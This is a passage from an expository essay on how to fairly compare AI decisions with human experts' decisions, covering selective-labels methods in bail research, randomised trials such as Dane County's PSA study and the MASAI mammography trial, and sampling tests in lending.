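Agreement is often low among human experts too. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 physicians rated 319 cases with an overall κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of only 0.28. Random errors in judging pull a win rate towards 50%. Suppose the AI's choice is truly better in 70% of cases and each judge recognises the better choice 75% of the time. The AI's measured win rate is then 60%, since 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6. Two such judges would agree on 62.5% of cases if their errors were independent, which gives a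 κ of about 0.2.

For questions with a factual answer, researchers can add a second round where judges learn the answer and reconsider. If the AI's win rate rises because the judges had shared the doctor's mistake, the second verdict is better. If it rises on questions about acceptable risk, the rise is more likely due to hindsight or outcome bias.

Even perfect blinding can't correct a biased choice of cases. In the earlier calculation, hiding from the judge that the human choices failed would lower the equally good AI's win rate from 75% to 61.5%, but not to 50%. On the hospital's 20 files, blinding would change nothing, because the AI would still have 16 correct diagnoses and the doctors none.

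## Outcomes of the choice that was not made

Even a well-blinded judge can only estimate how an untried choice would have turned out. In chess, an engine can score a move that nobody played, but most decisions have no comparable tool, so researchers have to estimate the missing outcome some other way.

Researchers have worked on this problem most in the study of bail. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. According to *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), judges in New York City base this decision on a prediction of whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. If the judge releases the defendant, court records later show whether that was a mistake. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have come back, so nobody can check whether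 an algorithm that would have released them was right.

### What the records leave out

Each defendant has two potential outcomes. Let Y(release) be 1 if the defendant would miss court after being released and 0 if not. Y(detain) is defined the same way for detention, and it is always 0 because the jail brings its inmates to court. The only unknown is Y(release) for the people the judge detained.

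| | Algorithm would release | Algorithm would detain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | Same choice, Y(release) known | Different choices, Y(release) known |
| Judge detained | Different choices, Y(release) unknown | Same choice, Y(release) unknown |

A researcher who drops the cases without an outcome drops every defendant the judge detained. Suppose the judge detained 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 200 of the 300 would have come back to court if released. The test then counts neither the 200 needless detentions an algorithm could have avoided nor the mistakes it would have made by releasing the other 100.

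Estimating a detained defendant's missing outcome from released defendants with the same age, charges and record can mislead, because the judge saw more than the record. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, gives a gang tattoo and expressions of remorse as examples. A judge might release one of two similar defendants and detain the other because he said he was leaving the state. If the released man appears in court, assuming that the detained man would have done the same makes a sensible detention look pointless. This error favours the algorithm. When the judge knows things that aren't in the records, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible answers. A single number requires the further assumption that, among people with the same recorded facts, chance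 determines whose outcome is missing.

### Borrowing the outcomes of lenient judges

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges to avoid guessing at missing outcomes. Suppose each judge in a court gets 1,000 defendants, assigned roughly at random.

1. Take the most lenient judge, who released 900 defendants. The records show that 180 of them missed court.
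2. Have the algorithm rank these 900 by risk and detain the riskiest 200 on paper.
3. This leaves 700 released defendants, as many as a stricter judge released.
4. Count the missed court dates in both groups of 700. Say there are 90 in the algorithm's group and 120 in the stricter judge's.

Every outcome in this comparison really happened. Choosing the 200 at random would have left about 140 missed court dates, so the stricter judge did better than random choice and worse than the algorithm. The release rates have to be equal because anyone can reduce missed court dates by detaining more people.

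The method depends on how cases are assigned to judges. If the lenient judge worked in a court that handled only minor offences, the algorithm would start with easier defendants than the stricter judge had.

Contraction leaves in jail the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained, so the result of 90 depends on both the lenient judge's decisions and the algorithm's. Working alone, the algorithm might have released 40 of those 100 in place of 40 others. If the remaining 660 people it released include 80 who missed court, its total could be anything from 80 to 120, depending on how many of those 40 would have missed court. At 120, it would have no advantage over the stricter judge. The uncertainty shrinks if the court has a judge who releases nearly everybody. Contraction also can't test an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge did, because there are no outcomes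 for those extra people.

### How much the algorithm could improve on judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared an algorithm with New York's judges, again relying on the nearly random assignment of cases. In one of their simulations, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. Racial disparities could fall at the same time.

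These gains are large, but they are the upper end of a simulation's results. Even the most lenient judges had jailed some defendants, so Kleinberg's team had to try several assumptions about what those defendants would have done if released.

The pattern of the judges' decisions makes a substantial advantage plausible. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise it, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges detained more people at every level of risk, not just the riskiest. Judges also tended to be too lenient with high-risk defendants facing a minor charge and too harsh with low-risk defendants facing a serious one.

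A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did. It presumably learned their usual policy without their day-to-day variation, so part of the algorithm's advantage is consistency. A second-human control wouldn't remove that part, because another judge would be inconsistent too. That part should remain, since consistency is a strength when the same rule has to be applied to thousands of cases.

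The main objection is that judges may have aims the algorithm ignores, which economists call the omitted payoff problem. If a judge releases a risky defendant so that he can keep his job, a comparison based only on risk would count the release as a mistake even if keeping the job justified it. The objection is weaker in New York than elsewhere, because state law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant wouldn't return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues also found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and the gains remained after they accounted for defendants' employment and marital status.

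Whether a defendant is jailed before trial also depends on more than the judge's decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how a judge decides whether to set bail and how much, and the defendant then pays or doesn't. A defendant may stay in jail because they can't pay an amount the judge expected them to afford. Counting this as a decision to detain attributes the detention to the judge's prediction when the cause was the defendant's lack of money.

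### Proving a mistake without knowing the judge's aims

Ashesh Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) examines when researchers can establish that a judge predicted badly, rather than had information they lack or wanted something different. The idea is that a judge who predicts well and cares about missed court dates detains people whose risk is above some level. That level depends on the judge's values, but wherever it is, the people the judge releases can't be riskier on average than the people the judge detains.

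The test needs an upper limit on the risk of the detained defendants, which can be calculated from the decisions of lenient judges. Suppose a lenient judge sees 100 defendants of type B, for example those with a serious charge and a clean record. The judge releases 90, and 12 of them miss court. If all 100 had been released, between 12 and 22 would have missed court, depending on how many of the 10 detained defendants would have done so. A strict judge with 100 similar defendants releases 60, of whom 8 miss court. So between 4 and 14 of the strict judge's 40 detained defendants would have missed court, which is at most 35%.

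If the strict judge also releases defendants of type A, with a minor charge and a long record, and 45% of them miss court, no degree of strictness can explain both decisions. Extra information from the courtroom can't explain them either, because the limit of 35% already applies to the particular people the judge chose to detain. The judge might still have a reason to treat the two types differently, such as a belief that serious charges deserve jail whatever the risk. That would explain both decisions, so the researcher has to rule it out by assumption.

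Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York's judges make systematic prediction mistakes. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that the study covered 758,027 decisions, but wrongly presents the 20% as how much more accurate algorithms are. In Rambachan's simulations, replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's only where the judges made systematic mistakes improved outcomes. Replacing all their decisions had mixed results that depended on how one weighs jailing against missed court dates.

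Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer studied a medical version of the problem in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022). Emergency department doctors decide which patients to test for a heart attack, and untested patients have no result. But a missed heart attack often shows up later, when the patient comes back seriously ill or dies. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained an algorithm to predict risk from the information available at the time and looked at where doctors' testing decisions didn't match the predicted risk.

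Doctors tested many patients with a predictably low risk, who gained nothing from the test, and failed to test many with a predictably high risk, some of whom went on to have serious heart problems. A general tendency to test too much or too little would have produced only one of these errors. The study also selected the questionable decisions by predicted risk, before looking at how the patients fared, so the selection doesn't favor the algorithm as a collection of missed heart attacks would.

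Later illness is an imperfect substitute for a test result, since a patient can die of something else, and the doctor may have had a good reason not to test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked their findings by comparing patients across hospital shifts, because doctors test more on some shifts than on others. The shift a patient gets is largely a matter of chance, much like the judge a defendant gets. The comparison confirmed the findings.

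### Randomising the advice

Researchers are lucky when judges are assigned nearly at random, and critics can always question how random the assignment was. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge decided all 1,891 cases but received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in only about half of them, chosen at random. The PSA is a simple points score based on age and criminal history, and it recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return.

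Randomisation makes it possible to compare the judge's accuracy with and without advice, even though nobody knows how defendants given cash bail would have behaved if released on a signed promise. Suppose the judge decides 1,000 randomly assigned cases alone and another 1,000 with advice. The number of defendants who would behave well if released on a promise, N, is then about the same in both groups. If the judge alone releases 700 of these defendants, the other N − 700 got cash bail unnecessarily. If the judge with advice releases 720, that number is N − 720. The advice therefore prevented about 20 unnecessary bail decisions, whatever N is.

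In the actual trial, the advice made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. The judge agreed with the PSA 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but still went against it in about a quarter of cases.

The trial had no group in which the PSA made the decision alone, so that comparison yields only a range. These are the 943 cases that the judge decided without advice:

| | PSA recommends a promise | PSA recommends cash bail |
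|---|---|---|
| Judge chose a promise | 510 | 195 |
| Judge chose cash bail | 89 | 149 |

If 5% of the 195 defendants in the top right committed a new violent crime, the same share as in the whole trial, then the PSA was right about roughly 10 of them and the judge about 185, a difference of 175. Nobody knows who was right about the 89 defendants in the bottom left. But even if the PSA was right about all of them, the judge would still have been right about 86 more defendants, or 9% of all cases, so under this assumption the missing outcomes can't change who was right more often.

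In their fuller analysis, which accounts for defendants' characteristics and sampling error, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the PSA alone would make significantly more errors about violent crime than the judge. D'Amour notes that using both halves of the trial, as this analysis does, gives a narrower range than an older approach that compares the algorithm only with the most lenient human arrangement.

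The verdict assumes that an unnecessary demand for cash is as bad as an unprevented violent crime. If one violent crime counts as much as ten unnecessary demands, then on the 195 defendants the PSA gains 100 points and loses 185. It could make up the 85-point deficit on the other 89 defendants, so the trial no longer shows which is better. People may well disagree about the weights, especially when the two errors harm different people. D'Amour points out that in lending, a default harms the lender and a wrongful refusal harms the applicant.

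Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have lowered accuracy, according to the same paper. That version dates from October 2024, so the finding is no guide to current models. The PSA is even older technology and much simpler than the algorithm Kleinberg's team built for New York, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons of algorithms with judges have mixed results, which may partly reflect the tool tested, and that algorithmic advice to judges has so far had modest effects at most. They also describe research by Angelova and colleagues in which some judges who overrode an algorithm did better than it would have. Those judges seemed to use relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse tended to jail people for having an address in another state, which predicts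 little.

### Trials of whole ways of working

A trial can also randomise the entire procedure and wait for the outcome. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists in this group could also see the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

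*The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that the AI procedure was not appreciably worse, and it succeeded. It didn't establish that the procedure prevents interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes a ratio of 1, meaning no difference. But radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, so equal results would already be a considerable gain.

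The MASAI trial randomised women before anyone had read their images, so none were selected because a radiologist had made a mistake. But the trial compares two ways of working that both involve radiologists, so it can't show how the AI would do alone, or whether the benefit came from the risk scores, the marks, or the closer attention that radiologists gave to high-risk images.

The same applies to *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), a randomised study in which Abel Brodeur, David Valenta and colleagues gave teams drawn from 288 researchers seven hours to reproduce published results in social science. (This is a different Brodeur from the one behind the Boston emergency study.) At each of seven events, the organisers first randomly assigned participants to teams with others who used the same software and attended the same way, online or in person.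 They then randomly assigned each team to work without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or under ChatGPT's direction.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Assignment was random, so the better researchers didn't choose one way of working, and the large gaps are unlikely to reflect who was in which team. The difference between human-only and AI-assisted teams is statistically significant for major errors but not for minor ones.

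The organisers picked papers that they already knew contained coding errors. This selects on human error, but the papers' original authors made those errors and weren't competing. All three kinds of team faced the same set of errors. One measure, the share of known errors that a team found, may slightly favour people, because human checkers compiled the list and would have missed any error that only an AI would notice.

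The study's age limits its use much more. The events took place between February and November 2024, and the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The "AI-led" set-up was also unusual, because the researchers weren't allowed to read the paper or look at the code and data, and had to pass everything through a chat window. Abel Brodeur's team regard the 37% as a lower bound on what a properly built autonomous system could do. The study is useful as a record of that set-up in 2024, but it can't show how today's AI agents compare with researchers.

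### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

For some decisions, researchers can carry out both choices. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang, did this with ideas for research on language models. In an earlier study, before anyone had tried the ideas, expert reviewers rated those written by an AI as more novel than those written by experts.

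In the new study, 43 researchers each received a randomly assigned idea from either the AI or a human expert. Each spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper on the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures. With 43 projects, that final ranking is less certain than the finding that the AI's scores fell more. A plan can look good on paper but need data that nobody has, or depend on an effect that turns out to be tiny. Reviewers evidently missed such problems more often in the AI's ideas.

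This matters for every comparison in which a judge weighs an AI's untried proposal. In Anthropic's test on 129 research detours, nobody had tried the steps that the model suggested. If a fifth of Mythos Preview's wins would have turned into losses once someone tried them, and none of its losses into wins, its win rate would fall from 64% to 51%. We have no evidence of the real share. The study by Si and colleagues may not be a good guide, because its ideas came from a 2024 model and a whole research project has many more ways to fail than a single debugging step. But the test can't rule out such a fall, and blinding the judge wouldn't prevent it.

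### Running both options on a sample

The most direct remedy is to try the AI's choice on a random sample of decisions. For research steps, code or data analyses, one team can follow the human's choice and another the AI's, starting from the same point. This takes roughly twice the resources for each sampled decision. A patient or a defendant can't go through both options, so evaluators have to assign one at random and compare the outcomes of the two groups.

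A trial needs far fewer cases if it randomises only the cases where the AI and the human disagree. Suppose they disagree in 10% of cases, and in those the AI's choice succeeds 60% of the time and the human's 55%. When they agree, the choice succeeds 80% of the time. If a trial randomised every case, the difference in success rates would be half a percentage point, and the trial would need about 217,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. A trial of disagreements alone would need about 3,100 of them, and finding those would take roughly 31,000 cases.

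Lenders can work out fairly precisely whether such a test is worth the money. Suppose a lender turns down 20,000 applicants a year whom an AI would have accepted. Each wants to borrow $500 and would pay $100 in interest, and a borrower who defaults repays nothing. The loans then make a profit if fewer than one in six borrowers default. The lender approves 200 of these applicants at random, which is enough to distinguish a default rate of 40% from one of 10%. If 40% default, the lender loses about $28,000 and learns that its loan officers were right to reject these applicants. If only 10% default, it earns about $8,000 on the test and could earn about $800,000 a year by accepting all such applicants.

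The 200 applicants have to be chosen at random. If the loan officers chose them, they would probably pick the most promising, and the default rate among those 200 would underestimate the rate for the rest.

*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) treats lending as a trade-off between the cost of learning which applicants repay and the benefit to later decisions. In the simplest version, where the lender can't tell applicants apart, the best policy is to accept them as long as the estimated chance of repayment stays above a threshold that rises as repayment records accumulate. A loan that looks slightly unprofitable can be worth making at the start for the information it provides, but after a thousand loans one more record adds little.

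In court or in a hospital, the people put at risk by the experiment may not be the ones who benefit. Few would accept a coin toss that frees a defendant the judge believes to be dangerous. A hospital might therefore let its doctors exempt any patient for whom they consider the AI's choice unsafe. This is reasonable, but the result then applies only to the remaining cases. If doctors exempt 400 of 1,000 disagreements and the AI does better on the other 600, it may have done so only because the doctors exempted the cases where it was most wrong. The hospital should at least report the number of exemptions, and it could ask blinded experts to review a sample of them.
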